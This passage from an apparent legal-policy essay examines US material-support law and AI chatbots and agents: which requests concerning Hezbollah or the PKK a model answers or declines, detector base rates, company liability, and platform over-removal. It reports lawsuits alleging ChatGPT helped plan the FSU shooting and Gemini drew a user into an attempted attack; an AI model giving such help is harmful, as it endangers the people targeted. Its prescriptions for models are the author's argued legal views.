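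Richardson has the better reading of *Humanitarian Law Project*, whose majority refused to require a link between the support and the group's crimes. But Wynn is right that the government's position makes the word "material" meaningless. Its lawyers argued that the law was designed to cut off all support, and they offered no example of support that would be immaterial. Richardson's test avoids both problems by requiring that help have some meaningful effect on what the group can achieve. Its result still seems wrong for a man whom armed guards would not let out. The Fourth Circuit left open whether the law excuses people who act under duress.

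The government told the justices that the decision conflicts with rulings by at least three other appeals courts (Kunzelman, 2026, *Supreme Court will review asylum case of Nigerian man who cooked meals*). JNS's *Supreme Court to Hear Case on Defining 'Material Support' for Terrorism* (2026) suggests that the case could also have far-reaching effects on criminal prosecutions. The direct effect may be smaller, because the definition behind Section 2339B covers any service, which leaves a court less room to ask whether a service was important enough. But lawyers will quote whatever the justices write about the shared phrase "material support", and AI companies that use the phrase without defining it may too.

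### The Humanitarian Law Project's plans as requests to a model

The plaintiffs in *Humanitarian Law Project* litigated for twelve years over work that a chatbot can now do in minutes. A user can bring each of their plans to a model as a general question or as a request to do the work for the group.

| The plaintiffs' plan | As anyone might ask | As the group might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Teach international law | Explain how the laws of war apply to rebels | Prepare a course for our commanders based on our current disputes |
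| Teach petitioning at the UN | Explain who can file a human rights complaint and what it must contain | Draft our complaint from these files |
| Help negotiate peace | Compare the ceasefires in Sri Lanka and Colombia | Write our opening position for Thursday's talks |
| Help claim tsunami aid | Explain how survivors can apply | Complete the application for our relief office |
| Advocate for Kurds or Tamils | Write an article supporting Kurdish self-government | Write it for our spokesman to publish |

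A model should answer all the general questions and decline the jobs for the group. Someone who asks a general question may belong to the PKK, but so may a stranger who asks a law professor a question after a public lecture, and nobody expects the professor to check the stranger's affiliations before answering.

The jobs are also peaceful, which makes refusing them uncomfortable. Justice Breyer doubted that such lessons lead to violence, and his doubt applies equally to a chatbot's draft. An American company still has a strong legal reason to refuse, and it should give the user that reason rather than pretend the petition is dangerous. A company could make an exception by adjusting its safeguards for a mediator whose work the Secretary of State has approved in advance. Aid workers who negotiate with a group to reach civilians need separate treatment, because their work is for the civilians.

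### Freed resources and answers that anyone could get

The Supreme Court reasoned that peaceful help frees a group's other resources for violence. An answer that anyone could get frees very few resources. For example, the United Nations explains on its website how to file a human rights complaint. If a PKK member asks a model instead, the PKK saves perhaps an hour of someone's reading, which seems unlikely to help it carry out an attack.

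Something can count as assistance even if it is easy to get. The Justice Department compared Ozurumba's meals to petrol for the group's vehicles. Anyone can buy petrol, but a donor who supplies it saves the group money. A general explanation is available free in many places, so providing one does not save the group money.

The savings grow when the model does work that the group would otherwise pay for. A press office that gets forty posts a week in five languages no longer needs translators. The Sixth Circuit applied this reasoning in *Hosseini v. Nielsen* (2018), an immigration case that Wynn discusses. It found that a man who copied and handed out flyers for two groups had freed some of their communications resources for other uses. The weekly posts correspond to the private chef in Richardson's comparison, and the general explanation to the hot dog.

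Iqbal's case fits the argument badly. Al-Manar paid him, so the arrangement left Hezbollah with less money but gave it access to American viewers. A company therefore can't rely on a group paying for its subscription like any other customer, since the service may be worth far more to the group than its price.

Refusing to draft the group's petition may not achieve much, because the group may be able to get the same text from an openly published model that runs on its own computer. Some people would conclude that a model may as well draft the petition, but that reasoning would excuse any supplier with a competitor. The argument is persuasive for general explanations because these are already public and the model adds little, whereas a petition built from the group's own files does not exist until someone drafts it.

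### Eight requests about Hezbollah

The following requests move from Hezbollah's history to the operation of its website. They could come from one user in a single conversation.

1. "How did Hezbollah begin?" This asks for description. The model should explain the Israeli invasion of Lebanon in 1982 and Iran's part in building the movement, and should include its early attacks.

2. "Why does it run clinics?" The user now wants reasons, so the answer is analysis. The model should say that the clinics meet a real need and also win support, if that is what the evidence shows.

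3. "How does an organisation complain to the UN about an air strike?" The user is now asking for a skill. It is a peaceful skill, and the question doesn't say who will use it. The model should answer in full, even though the previous two questions were about Hezbollah.

4. "Write an open letter to the UN from me about the strikes on Hezbollah's clinics." The text could now help Hezbollah's case, but the user will sign it and decides what it says. This is independent advocacy, and the model should write the letter using facts that the user can support.

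5. "A friend in Hezbollah's press office sent me some points to add." There is now contact with the group, so the model should ask who decides on the final text. If the user does, it can help to report the points openly as Hezbollah's claims, and should warn an American user that arranging the letter with the office could be a crime. If the office has to approve the letter, the model should decline.

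6. "Now draft a petition for our leadership to sign. The casualty files are attached." The user has named the recipient, put the leadership in charge and supplied internal material, which leaves little doubt about any part of coordinated assistance. The model should decline to draft the petition, and can mention that the UN publishes its own instructions. A woman whose son died in the same strike should still get help with her own complaint, even if she votes for Hezbollah.

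7. "Write this month's posts and fundraising appeals for our website, in five languages." The work would now raise money and replace paid staff. The model should refuse the whole task, including outlines and comments on earlier appeals. The company has good grounds to review the account, because the user has said whom they work for.

8. "Here is the password. Run the site, answer the donors, and move it if the host shuts it down." The model would no longer be supplying text for a person to use. It would be publishing, collecting money and evading a shutdown for as long as the group wished. It should refuse before it logs in.

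The open letter in the fourth request and the petition in the sixth might share most of their sentences. A press officer who knew the rule would make the fourth request and change the signature afterwards, and nothing in the text would reveal this. So the rule mostly stops people who are careless or honest about their work. It still makes deception less useful, because a user who hides the group's involvement can't easily supply its internal files, ask for drafts in its house style or hand over its passwords.

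### Agents

An agent is an AI model that carries out tasks with tools, such as a browser, an email account or a payment system. With a chatbot, a person normally reads the draft and decides whether to send it. An agent may send the draft, pay for printing and start on another before anyone looks. Its mistakes are therefore harder to reverse, and a rule applied only to its words will miss much of what it does, since a message like "Payment sent" is harmless as text even when the payment helps a proscribed group.

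An agent may also see better evidence than a chatbot does. For example, a web design firm in Beirut might use an agent to maintain forty clients' sites. While fixing a broken form on one of them, the agent might find that the form collects donations for Hezbollah's fighters. It would then have a reason to refuse the job that it didn't have at the start. It should stop work on that site, leave the form as it found it, tell the firm why, and carry on with the other thirty-nine. It should not delete the site or copy the donor list for the police, because it could be wrong about what it has found and the firm gave it access only to repair a form.

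An agent should check a payee against the official sanctions list before sending money, because it can't get the money back once the group has it. It can do this more reliably than it can judge whether an essay is propaganda. Many innocent people share names with people on the list, so if a name matches, the agent should pause and ask a human to compare other details, such as the date of birth or registered address.

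Companies also divide large jobs among several agents. One might translate a page, another might resize the photographs and a third might publish the result, while the instructions identifying the client as Hezbollah may reach only the agent that assigned the work. If each agent checks only its own piece, the whole job can pass. The agent that receives the original instructions should apply the rule before dividing the work, and include any information about the client when it assigns each piece.

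None of this requires agents to avoid a proscribed group's material. A researcher might have an agent visit Hezbollah's website every morning, save new statements and note which ones later disappear. The agent would copy the group's media automatically, as Osadzinski's program did, but the copies would go to the researcher, and neither Hezbollah nor its supporters would have asked for them.

### The cost of guessing affiliation

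A company might try to avoid these difficulties by predicting which users belong to a proscribed group. This example uses invented numbers that overstate a detector's likely accuracy. A chatbot receives 1,000,000 questions, each from a different person, and 100 of those people are acting for a group. The detector catches 99% of those 100 people and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
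|---|---|---|---|
| Acting for a group | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Everyone else | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,098 people flagged, 99 are acting for a group, about 1%. The detector wrongly flags so many people because almost everyone it examines is innocent. For nine in ten flags to be correct while the detector still catches 99 of the 100 people acting for a group, it could wrongly flag only 11 innocent people, about one in 91,000. A real detector would probably do much worse than this hypothetical one, because a competent press officer for a group tries to write like a student.

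If the model refuses everyone the detector flags, it turns away about 100 innocent people for each person acting for a group. Refusing a question about Hezbollah's history gains the company nothing, because Hezbollah's press officers already know the answer. People who ask more questions are also more likely to be wrongly refused. If each question has an independent 1% chance of a false flag, a student who asks 100 questions has a 63% chance of being falsely flagged at least once.

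Guesses about who is asking are more accurate when the request itself supplies evidence. Suppose 1,000 requests ask for fundraising appeals written in a group's own voice, and 100 of them come from people acting for the group. The same detector would flag 99 of those 100 requests and 9 of the other 900, so about 92% of its flags would be right. But a model doesn't need a detector to decline such a request, because the wording already shows what the user wants. Refusals should therefore depend on the task and what the user has revealed, not on a prediction about who the user is.

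A detector is better used to pick out accounts for review, provided that a person checks each one before the company suspends anyone. At ten minutes each, the 10,098 flags would take about 1,683 hours, or 42 weeks of full-time work. If the reviewers were also right 99% of the time, both about users acting for a group and about those who were not, and their mistakes were independent of the detector's, they would confirm 98 people acting for a group and 100 who were not. Assuming independent mistakes is optimistic, because a Lebanese student who writes in Arabic, quotes Hezbollah and says "we" about the people of her village could easily mislead the software and the reviewer in the same way. Reviewers should look for other kinds of evidence, such as a shared payment card or a text that later appeared on the group's site, and suspended users need a way to appeal.

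Even after that review, about half of the people a company reported to the police would be innocent. A user who is wrongly refused an answer can rephrase the question or go elsewhere. But a person reported to the police as a terrorist's helper may face a search, lose a job or have trouble at a border, and restoring the account can't undo that. A company should therefore not report anyone because of a predicted affiliation. If a user describes a planned attack, the company should report the plan, whether or not the user belongs to a group.

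## Whether an AI company could itself be liable

A Hezbollah press officer who uses a chatbot to draft an appeal for funds very probably commits an offence under Section 2339B, but it is much less clear whether the company that runs the chatbot does. The statute applies to companies as well as people. In 2022 the French cement maker Lafarge pleaded guilty to conspiring to provide material support to Islamic State and another listed group, and agreed to pay about $778 million. It had paid both groups to keep its factory in Syria running. Unlike Lafarge's executives, who knew whom they were paying, an AI company usually doesn't know who is using its chatbot.

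### Whether a chatbot's answer is a service to the group

In *Humanitarian Law Project*, the Supreme Court took "service" to mean something close to work that another person commands or pays for. A draft that a chatbot writes on the instructions of a proscribed group's press officer fits that description well, but only if the work is for the group. A chatbot that helps a Hezbollah member with his daughter's algebra provides a service to him but not to Hezbollah.

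The company can reply that it offers the same tool to everyone and has arranged nothing with Hezbollah. This defense is good until the company learns what the user's job is, and weaker after that. The statute's list of material support includes communications equipment and makes no exception for ordinary goods sold at the usual price, so a shop that knowingly sold radios to Hezbollah could not defend itself by pointing to its other customers.

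Lawyers have argued about social media companies in much the same way. Cole suggested in 2012 that the reasoning of *Humanitarian Law Project* might make a platform guilty just for letting a listed group keep an account. Douek thinks such a prosecution should fail under the First Amendment, because the platform only lets the group use a generally available service for speech that is mostly protected. She wrote in March 2025 that nobody had litigated how the material-support law applies to listed groups' use of social media, and that the government had given no public sign that it planned to prosecute a platform. Victims' families had raised the issue in civil suits, but courts dismissed them on other grounds.

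The government has taken a broad view of hosting under the sanctions laws. Douek notes that in 2021 the Justice Department shut down foreign websites on the basis that American servers were providing "website and domain services" to their sanctioned owners.

### What *Twitter v. Taamneh* leaves open

On 1 January 2017 an Islamic State gunman killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. Relatives of Nawras Alassaf, one of the dead, sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. They relied on 18 U.S.C. 2333(d), which lets victims of international terrorism claim damages from anyone who aids and abets an attack "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". The family argued that the companies knew Islamic State was using their platforms and had done too little to stop it.

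The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). Aiding and abetting requires "conscious and culpable participation", according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*, but the companies had treated Islamic State like any other user. The justices also compared them to phone companies, which are not normally to blame for the crimes callers arrange.

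*Taamneh* does not settle how Section 2339B would apply. The family in that case had to show that the companies consciously took part in wrongdoing, whereas a prosecutor under Section 2339B has to connect the support only to an organisation. Douek points out that the Court relied mainly on the absence of any intention to help Islamic State or any active step to do so, and Section 2339B does not require that intention. A company could therefore win a case like *Taamneh* and still be guilty of providing material support.

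*Taamneh* is still somewhat useful to a platform, because the justices were reluctant to treat a failure to remove users as help. It is less useful to an AI company, because a company whose chatbot has drafted an appeal for Hezbollah can't describe that as a failure to act.

### A hosted account and a generated answer

| | Account on a social network | Chatbot's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who composes the words | The user | The company's system, at the user's request |
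| How far the company tailors it | Little, since everyone gets the same tools | Closely, to the user's facts, language and purpose |
| Section 230 in a civil suit | Often a strong defence | A doubtful defence |
| Section 230 in a federal prosecution | No defence | No defence |

Section 230, a 1996 law, protects online services from being sued as the publisher of information that someone else provides. The law treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as a provider of it. When Hezbollah posts an appeal on Facebook, Hezbollah is a provider because it created the appeal. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), a federal appeals court in New York relied on Section 230 to dismiss claims by victims of Hamas attacks and their families.

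A company would struggle to argue that an appeal came entirely from someone else if its chatbot composed the wording. The argument is strongest when a user pastes in a finished speech and asks the chatbot to correct the spelling, and weakest when the user types one line and receives five hundred words. Translation falls somewhere between, because the ideas are the user's but the chatbot writes the English sentences.

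The Supreme Court agreed to interpret Section 230 in *Gonzalez v. Google*, a companion case to *Taamneh* about recommended videos. As the Transnational Litigation Blog explains, the Court then decided the case on the same ground as *Taamneh* and left the Section 230 question open. During the hearing, Justice Gorsuch had suggested that Section 230 would not protect text composed by AI. His remark is not binding, but it closely follows the statute's wording.

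Section 230 expressly does not limit the enforcement of federal criminal law. It could determine whether a victim can sue OpenAI for damages, but it would not stop a prosecutor from charging the company under Section 2339B.

### Speech or product

Courts have only begun to decide whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the companion service Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son became attached to one of its chatbots and killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words, partly because users have a right to receive them. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, wrote that she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech. She let product liability claims proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed.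 The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court ruled on the question.

An AI company would have trouble claiming both First Amendment protection and Section 230 immunity for the same output. Section 230 covers only content that someone else provided, and the company can hardly say that of its own speech. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia used this reasoning against TikTok in 2024, when it held that Section 230 did not cover the platform's video recommendations because they were TikTok's own expression.

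In a material-support case, convincing the court that speech is at issue might not help the company much, because the plaintiffs in *Humanitarian Law Project* did so and still lost. A company that failed to convince the court would be worse off, since it could not ask for the demanding review those plaintiffs received.

### Lawsuits over attacks

Several families have sued AI companies over completed or attempted attacks. The cases are about whether the companies contributed to violence by individuals, not whether they helped a proscribed group. But the cases may influence what courts expect a company to do with what it learns.

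In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. The widow of Tiru Chabba, one of the victims, sued OpenAI in May 2026. According to PBS News' *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* (2026), state authorities had disclosed that ChatGPT told the gunman when and where on campus he could find the most victims, and which gun and ammunition to use. He also learned that an attack gets more attention if children are involved. The accused man has pleaded not guilty, according to TVP World's *OpenAI sued over alleged ChatGPT role in shooting*.

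OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT gave only publicly available information. This point is fair for types of ammunition but less persuasive for the cafeteria's peak times, which ChatGPT also supplied, according to the lawsuit described in The Decoder's *Lawsuit claims ChatGPT coached FSU shooter on gun operation*. Anyone could have observed those times in person, but they are useful to an attacker because they are combined with the rest of the plan. Public availability would also not be a defence under Section 2339A, which applies whether or not the help was hard to find.

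The other large group of cases concerns what OpenAI knew. In February 2026 a shooter attacked Tumbler Ridge Secondary School in British Columbia, and victims' families filed seven lawsuits in April. They allege that OpenAI employees flagged the shooter's conversations months before the attack and recommended telling the police, but that the company only deleted the account (Campus Security Today's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Assisted Canadian School Shooting* (2026) summarises the filings). If the families prove this, OpenAI can't compare itself to a phone company that knew nothing about its callers.

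Jonathan Gavalas's father is suing Google, alleging that its Gemini chatbot drew his son into a delusion that led him to attempt a mass-casualty attack near Miami's airport. No bystanders died, and Gavalas later killed himself in October 2025. Edelson (2026), the law firm bringing the case, calls it the first to allege that a chatbot helped plan such an attack.

### Zoom and Leila Khaled

A company may act on a legal risk before any court has assessed it. In September 2020, San Francisco State University was due to hold an online seminar with Leila Khaled, who took part in two plane hijackings in 1969 and 1970. She belongs to the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine (PFLP), a listed FTO. About a week before the event, the Lawfare Project, a pro-Israel legal group unconnected with the website Lawfare, warned the video-meeting company Zoom that giving Khaled a platform could be a crime,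 whatever she talked about.

According to The Intercept's *Zoom Censorship of Palestine Seminars Sparks Fight Over Academic Freedom* (2020), Zoom's head of compliance repeated the warning to the university. The university's lawyer replied that the university could not confirm Khaled's membership, and later that it disagreed with Zoom about the law. The organisers' lawyer said that Khaled was unpaid and would speak for herself. Zoom cancelled the seminar the day before it was due to start.

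Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, told The Intercept that the law did not cover the seminar, because the PFLP had nothing to do with it. The Lawfare Project's lawyer answered that nobody can hold a webinar without planning it with the speaker. Patel has the better argument, because planning an event with a member is not the same as planning it with the organisation. But the Supreme Court had declined to say how much contact with which members would be too much, so the Lawfare Project could still make its claim.

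Douek recounts that Zoom's representatives later called the law "not horribly clear" and said they were unsure whether hosting Khaled would be a service. They thought liability would require a very aggressive reading of the statute, but Zoom cancelled the seminar anyway. Losing one seminar did the company almost no harm, while even an unsuccessful prosecution could have been ruinous.

Zoom was not consistent either. That October it stopped three university events held in solidarity with the seminar and let at least eight others proceed. Khaled herself spoke at a different Zoom event that involved no university. In April 2021 Zoom promised universities more academic freedom, with an exception for "legal or regulatory risk", and then reportedly cancelled another of her events within about a week. FIRE, an American free speech group, said in *Zoom cancels another academic event with Leila Khaled*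 that Zoom should explain how it interprets the law, though it did not blame Zoom for the law being unclear. The same criticism applies to an AI company that forbids "material support" without defining it.

### The Treasury's change of mind

The Foundation for Global Political Exchange, an American nonprofit, runs small conferences at which journalists, academics and officials question politicians from across a country's political spectrum. In April 2022 it asked the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, whether it could include five speakers at an event in Beirut. Some were individually under sanctions, and two were leaders of Hezbollah. OFAC refused that December because it considered giving them a platform to speak a prohibited service.

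The foundation sued a year later, and in November 2024 OFAC withdrew its refusal as part of a settlement. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *OFAC Signals Policy Change on Holding Conferences with Sanctioned Speakers* (2024) lists the facts OFAC relied on. The foundation would make no payments for the speakers' benefit and would give them nothing of value, such as transport or lodging. It was organising the event on its own initiative and not on their behalf, and nobody would give or receive specialised training or assistance.

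Lawyers for the foundation note in Just Security's *Treasury’s Reversal on Sanctions Authority Is a Victory for Free Speech* that the new position also covers online events. They argue that this clears up much of the uncertainty from the Zoom affair, but it clears up less than that because Zoom was worried about the material-support law, while OFAC was interpreting sanctions. Even on sanctions, Morgan Lewis is more cautious, because the decision depends on the facts of one event. It remains unclear, for example, whether an organiser may promote a sanctioned speaker's appearance.

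OFAC's reasons are unfavourable to an AI company. A chatbot that drafts a speech for a Hezbollah official does so at his request, and the draft may well count as specialised assistance. If he pays for a subscription, there is also a financial transaction. A company that let the public question the same official through its product would be in a position much closer to the foundation's.

Two later decisions fit this distinction. In December 2025 the Treasury told the Middle East Studies Association that it could host Francesca Albanese, a UN expert under separate sanctions connected with the International Criminal Court. In 2026 Josh Paul, a foreign policy expert, asked whether he could testify in a Canadian case at the request of a sanctioned group's lawyers. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The ICC Sanctions and the Exchange of Ideas Across Borders*, the Treasury gave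 him a conditional, time-limited licence. The Treasury told the association it was free to proceed but gave Paul a licence, which suggests that it considers work requested by a sanctioned party more likely to be a service.

### The exemption for informational materials

American sanctions law has an exemption that might seem to protect a chatbot's output. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the President restrict dealings with foreign adversaries. Presidents had used earlier sanctions laws to keep out foreign books and newspapers, so Congress included protections for communication. It strengthened them in 1988 and again in 1994. The 1988 change, known as the Berman Amendment, denies the President the power to restrict trade in "informational materials".

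Companies have disagreed about what this allows. In 2020 four senators told Twitter to remove the accounts of Iran's supreme leader and foreign minister, and Twitter refused, citing the Berman Amendment. Instagram removed posts praising the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani after an American drone killed him, and said it was complying with sanctions law. Another law firm, Curtis (2024), thinks the Beirut settlement should reassure social media companies.

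The exemption does not amend Section 2339B. As OFAC explains in its public guidance, the 1977 Act limits the authority under which the government runs most sanctions programmes. Section 2339B does not depend on that authority because Congress enacted it directly as a criminal ban, so the exemption could not have protected Javed Iqbal from the material-support charge.

The exemption may not cover generated text, even under sanctions law. The Treasury's rules on Iran limit it to material that was complete before the transaction began, such as a published book, which excludes a report written to a customer's order. A chatbot's answer does not exist until someone asks for it, so on this reading it resembles the report.

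### The British debate

British law raises a different difficulty, because its offence of encouraging terrorism requires a human state of mind. If a chatbot told a teenager that a bombing was heroic and that he should copy it, the developer would not have written the message or known of it, and the teenager would only have received it. Jonathan Hall, then Britain's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, wrote in a newspaper article in January 2024 that it was hard to identify anyone the law could hold responsible, after a Character.AI chatbot posing as an Islamic State leader tried to recruit him.

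*The Terrorism Acts in 2023* (Hall, 2025) considers seven kinds of harm that terrorists might do with generative AI and judges "chatbot radicalisation" the most difficult problem. Hall recommended that the government consider a new race-hatred offence, which would ban creating or possessing computer programs designed to stir up hatred (John O'Groat Journal, *Terror laws watchdog warns of risk posed by extremists using AI*). He accepted that the threat was "purely theoretical" without more evidence of actual use (Computer Weekly, *Terrorist potential of generative AI 'purely theoretical'*).

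Hall's proposal would put responsibility on whoever builds a program for a hateful purpose. That seems fair, but it would miss the harder cases. Anthropic and OpenAI do not design their models to stir up hatred, so they would not be liable if a model praised a bombing by mistake. A chatbot built to recruit for Hezbollah might also avoid the offence if it never attacked anyone's race.

Existing law may cover some people who build chatbots to help others carry out terrorist attacks. In *The Terrorism Acts in 2024*, Hall (2026) recalls that a court convicted Husnain Rashid of preparing for terrorism partly because he had posted detailed instructions to help other people carry out attacks. Someone who filled a chatbot with attack manuals for the same purpose could face the same charge. Hall warns against stretching the idea of preparation to cover all encouragement.

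Hall's term ended in November 2026, and Rupert Jones succeeded him. The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation is reviewing the encouragement offence for the government. That review would be a good occasion to decide how the offence applies to text that no person wrote.

### What knowledge of a particular user would change

In the United States, an AI company's liability depends mainly on what it knows about the user. If a Hezbollah press officer asks for help with an appeal for funds and says it is coursework, the company does not know that it is supporting Hezbollah, and a prosecution should fail. A prosecution should also fail if the company knows only that some of its millions of users must be Hezbollah members, since every phone company knows the same about its customers.

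It is harder to say what a company knows when a user types "for our leadership to sign" and no employee reads it. American courts generally attribute to a company what its employees learn in their work, but a model is not an employee. An automatic flag doesn't settle whether the company knew, because most of the users it flags may be innocent. Still, under *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), courts can treat a defendant as knowing a fact if it believes the fact is highly probable and takes deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A company would therefore take a legal risk by switching off a filter because it kept finding Hezbollah's accounts, but probably not by never having built one.

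The company's legal position changes once an employee has reviewed an account and concluded that the user is drafting appeals for Hezbollah. If the company keeps serving the account, it begins to resemble Iqbal, who knew the channel he carried was Hezbollah's. Its claim to treat all customers alike no longer helps much, because it has chosen to keep serving this one. It should stop helping with the appeals at once. Section 2339B would probably still let it help the same person with algebra, but few companies could reliably separate the permitted requests from the prohibited ones, so most would close the account.

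Closing the account ends any support to the group but does nothing about a planned attack, which is the Tumbler Ridge families' complaint.

These rules discourage companies from reviewing suspicious accounts. A company that pays people to do so will learn things that could later be used to prosecute it, while a careless competitor stays ignorant and fairly safe. Congress could correct this by protecting companies that promptly stop helping a group once they discover who it is.

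## Effects on online speech, research and journalism

Zoom cancelled Leila Khaled's seminar to avoid a prosecution it thought unlikely. Douek argues that larger platforms make the same calculation about millions of posts, usually without mentioning the law, and remove much lawful speech as a result. Lawyers call this a chilling effect, meaning that fear of a broad or unclear rule deters people from doing things it does not forbid.

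### From a vague statute to a deleted post

Douek starts from the unsettled question of whether hosting a listed group's account is a "service" to the group. A single post is worth almost nothing to a platform compared with the cost of a prosecution, so a cautious company will delete more than the law requires. The law professor Seth Kreimer predicted this in 2006, calling such companies "the weakest link" in the protection of online speech.

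The company then has to apply its cautious rule to far more posts than people can read, so it relies on software that reacts to names, images and phrases but often can't distinguish a report of an attack from praise for it. When the number of posts rises sharply after an attack, companies may deliberately let the software act on weaker evidence.

No court reviews these removals, because the platform usually cites its own rules, leaving the user with no government order to challenge and no First Amendment claim against the company. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court also made it very hard to sue officials for informally pressuring a platform that had its own reasons to remove posts. Douek thinks this suits the government, which gets the removals without having to defend a reading of the statute.

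Douek compares the platforms to booksellers. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down a law that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even without knowing their contents, because sellers afraid of prosecution would stop stocking lawful books too. She concludes that Section 2339B is unconstitutional as applied to platforms, at least until Congress clarifies it. The comparison is imperfect because Section 2339B does require knowledge, so a platform that doesn't know who runs an account faces little legal risk. But a letter like the one Zoom received can give a platform that knowledge, and the platform must then guess whether hosting the account is a crime.

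Douek also disputes an assumption she finds in *Humanitarian Law Project*, that limits on speech with foreign groups do not affect American debate. Americans draw partly on posts from Gaza when they argue about it, so removing those posts affects that debate.

### Platform rules that go further than the law

In 2008 YouTube refused Senator Joe Lieberman's request to remove all videos featuring Islamist terrorist groups. It now closes any channel it reasonably believes belongs to a member of a designated terrorist organisation, and it bans content intended to praise violent extremist groups. Facebook took most of the names in the terrorism category of its internal blacklist directly from the US government, according to reporting from 2021 that Douek cites.

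The borrowed lists suggest that the law has some influence. The bans on praise are harder to interpret, because no reading of Section 2339B covers independent praise. Douek replies that a company trying to placate the government might well do more than the government demands. That is possible, but a company that found such praise repellent would write the same rule.

Her better evidence comes from platforms that advertise how little they moderate. Rumble, a video site, bans support for groups that the United States or Canada has designated. Truth Social, Donald Trump's platform, tells its users that "the law requires us" to exclude posts by terrorist organisations. These companies have less commercial reason to remove offensive material, so fear of liability is a plausible explanation for these rules. But their dependence on app stores and hosting firms could also explain them, and a company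 that has promised not to censor anyone may find it convenient to blame the law.

Al Jaloud, Al Khatib and colleagues, writing in 2019 for three digital rights groups, agreed that American platforms follow the US list but argued that the law does not require them to. They reported that, as a result, Facebook let users condemn the PKK but not praise it, and that Kurdish activists complained of repeated removals of posts that broke no rule. Facebook also deleted a picture of Hezbollah's leader behind a rainbow flag, which an Emirati journalist had posted as a joke about the leader's admirers on the Western left.

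### The deletion of Syrian war footage

In the summer of 2017 YouTube began using machine learning to find extremist videos, and the software also flagged footage that Syrian activists had filmed to document attacks on civilians. Eliot Higgins, the founder of the investigative group Bellingcat, said in ITPro's *YouTube wrongly removes Syria conflict videos* that a few wrong flags could lead YouTube to delete a whole channel.

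Counts of the lost material vary. Benton Institute's *Erasing History* reports that about 900 Syria-related channels disappeared within a few days. The Syrian Archive, a group that preserves such footage, reviewed around 900 groups and individuals and counted about 180 closures, according to The New Arab, so the figure of 900 may be the number reviewed, not the number closed. The archive got about 20 channels restored, which brought back some 400,000 videos. Al Jaloud and colleagues reported that at least 206,077 videos documenting rights violations had become unavailable between 2011 and May 2019, presumably not counting those restored. These included 381 videos of air strikes on hospitals and other medical facilities. Some of the videos may have disappeared for reasons unrelated to the new software, since the period begins six years before it was introduced.

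Whatever the exact number, the loss was serious because courts had used such material as evidence. A Swedish court had relied on Facebook and Twitter posts in a case about the killing of seven captured Syrian soldiers, and the International Criminal Court (ICC) had used online videos to support an arrest warrant for a Libyan commander. An uploader who is dead or in prison cannot appeal against a deletion.

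The episode is weak evidence about the material-support law, though. Tubefilter (2017) reported that YouTube adopted the software after large advertisers found their ads running beside terrorist propaganda and boycotted the site. People also reviewed most of the flagged videos before YouTube removed them, so the software was not solely to blame.

### BSR's review of Meta

In May 2021, during the fighting between Israel and Hamas, Meta hid search results for the hashtag #AlAqsa. People were using it for posts about the Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem, which Israeli police had entered a few days earlier. Meta later commissioned BSR, a sustainable business consultancy, to review its conduct, and BSR traced the mistake to human error by a worker in Meta's outsourced services. The worker had added the hashtag to a block list after taking terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade.

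BSR interviewed Meta's staff and people affected by its decisions, and examined internal data and individual cases. It reported in September 2022 that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user, and that Meta's systems had flagged Arabic posts as possible violations at a much higher rate. BSR attributed the difference in flagging largely to Meta's policies, which incorporated legal duties concerning foreign terrorist organisations, and to Meta having software for detecting hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew.

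The reviewers found no intentional bias, but Palestinians were more likely to break the rules because Hamas governs Gaza and Meta made no exception for praising a listed group in its role as a government. A Gazan who thanked the Hamas authorities for mending a water main risked a penalty that an Israeli thanking the city council for the same repair did not. Penalties under this policy were especially severe.

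BSR could not say what the right removal rates would have been, because nobody knew how many Arabic and Hebrew posts broke the rules. BSR did not publish the data. It also took no position on whether Meta's enforcement complied with the law, so its findings concern Meta's interpretation of its legal duties, which may have been too broad. The review covered only a few weeks of one conflict.

BSR asked Meta to explain publicly how it understood those duties. Meta (2022) only partly agreed, and said that it relied on its lawyers and the sanctions authorities. BSR also asked Meta to fund public research on how counterterrorism law should apply to platforms. According to Lawfare, this was the only one of the 21 recommendations on which Meta declined further action. When Meta began reviewing its definitions of praise and support, it said that any changes would comply with its legal obligations.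 That statement may be standard legal wording, or Meta's lawyers may think the law limits how much praise it can allow.

### How much of this the law causes

Douek concedes that the platforms' approach is "somewhat overdetermined". Most users don't want to see an execution, advertisers don't want to fund such content, and politicians complain when platforms leave it up. Foreign governments also influence platforms. Keller, in *Three Constitutional Thickets*, predicted that laws outside the United States would probably be the main influence on how platforms treat extremist content. Human Rights Watch (2022) blamed pressure from Israel, whose defence minister had publicly urged Meta to take down Palestinian content. Meta (2025) answered that it does not remove posts simply because a government asks, and first checks whether they break its own policies. This only partly answers the complaint,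 because if the policies are broad enough, a government can get lawful posts removed just by pointing them out.

To isolate the law's effect, a researcher would need a group whose legal status changed while little else did. The Houthis, who spent four weeks on the American list in early 2021, nearly fit. If deletions of posts about the Houthis rose and fell with the listing, while deletions of posts about a similar unlisted militia stayed level, the law would be the most likely cause. However, four weeks may be too short for a platform to rewrite its rules. The listing of the cartels in 2025 allows a longer comparison, but President Trump's wider campaign against them put political pressure on platforms at the same time. Either study would need deletion records that only the platforms hold. The platforms' internal legal advice would be more direct evidence, but Meta has refused to release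 its own.

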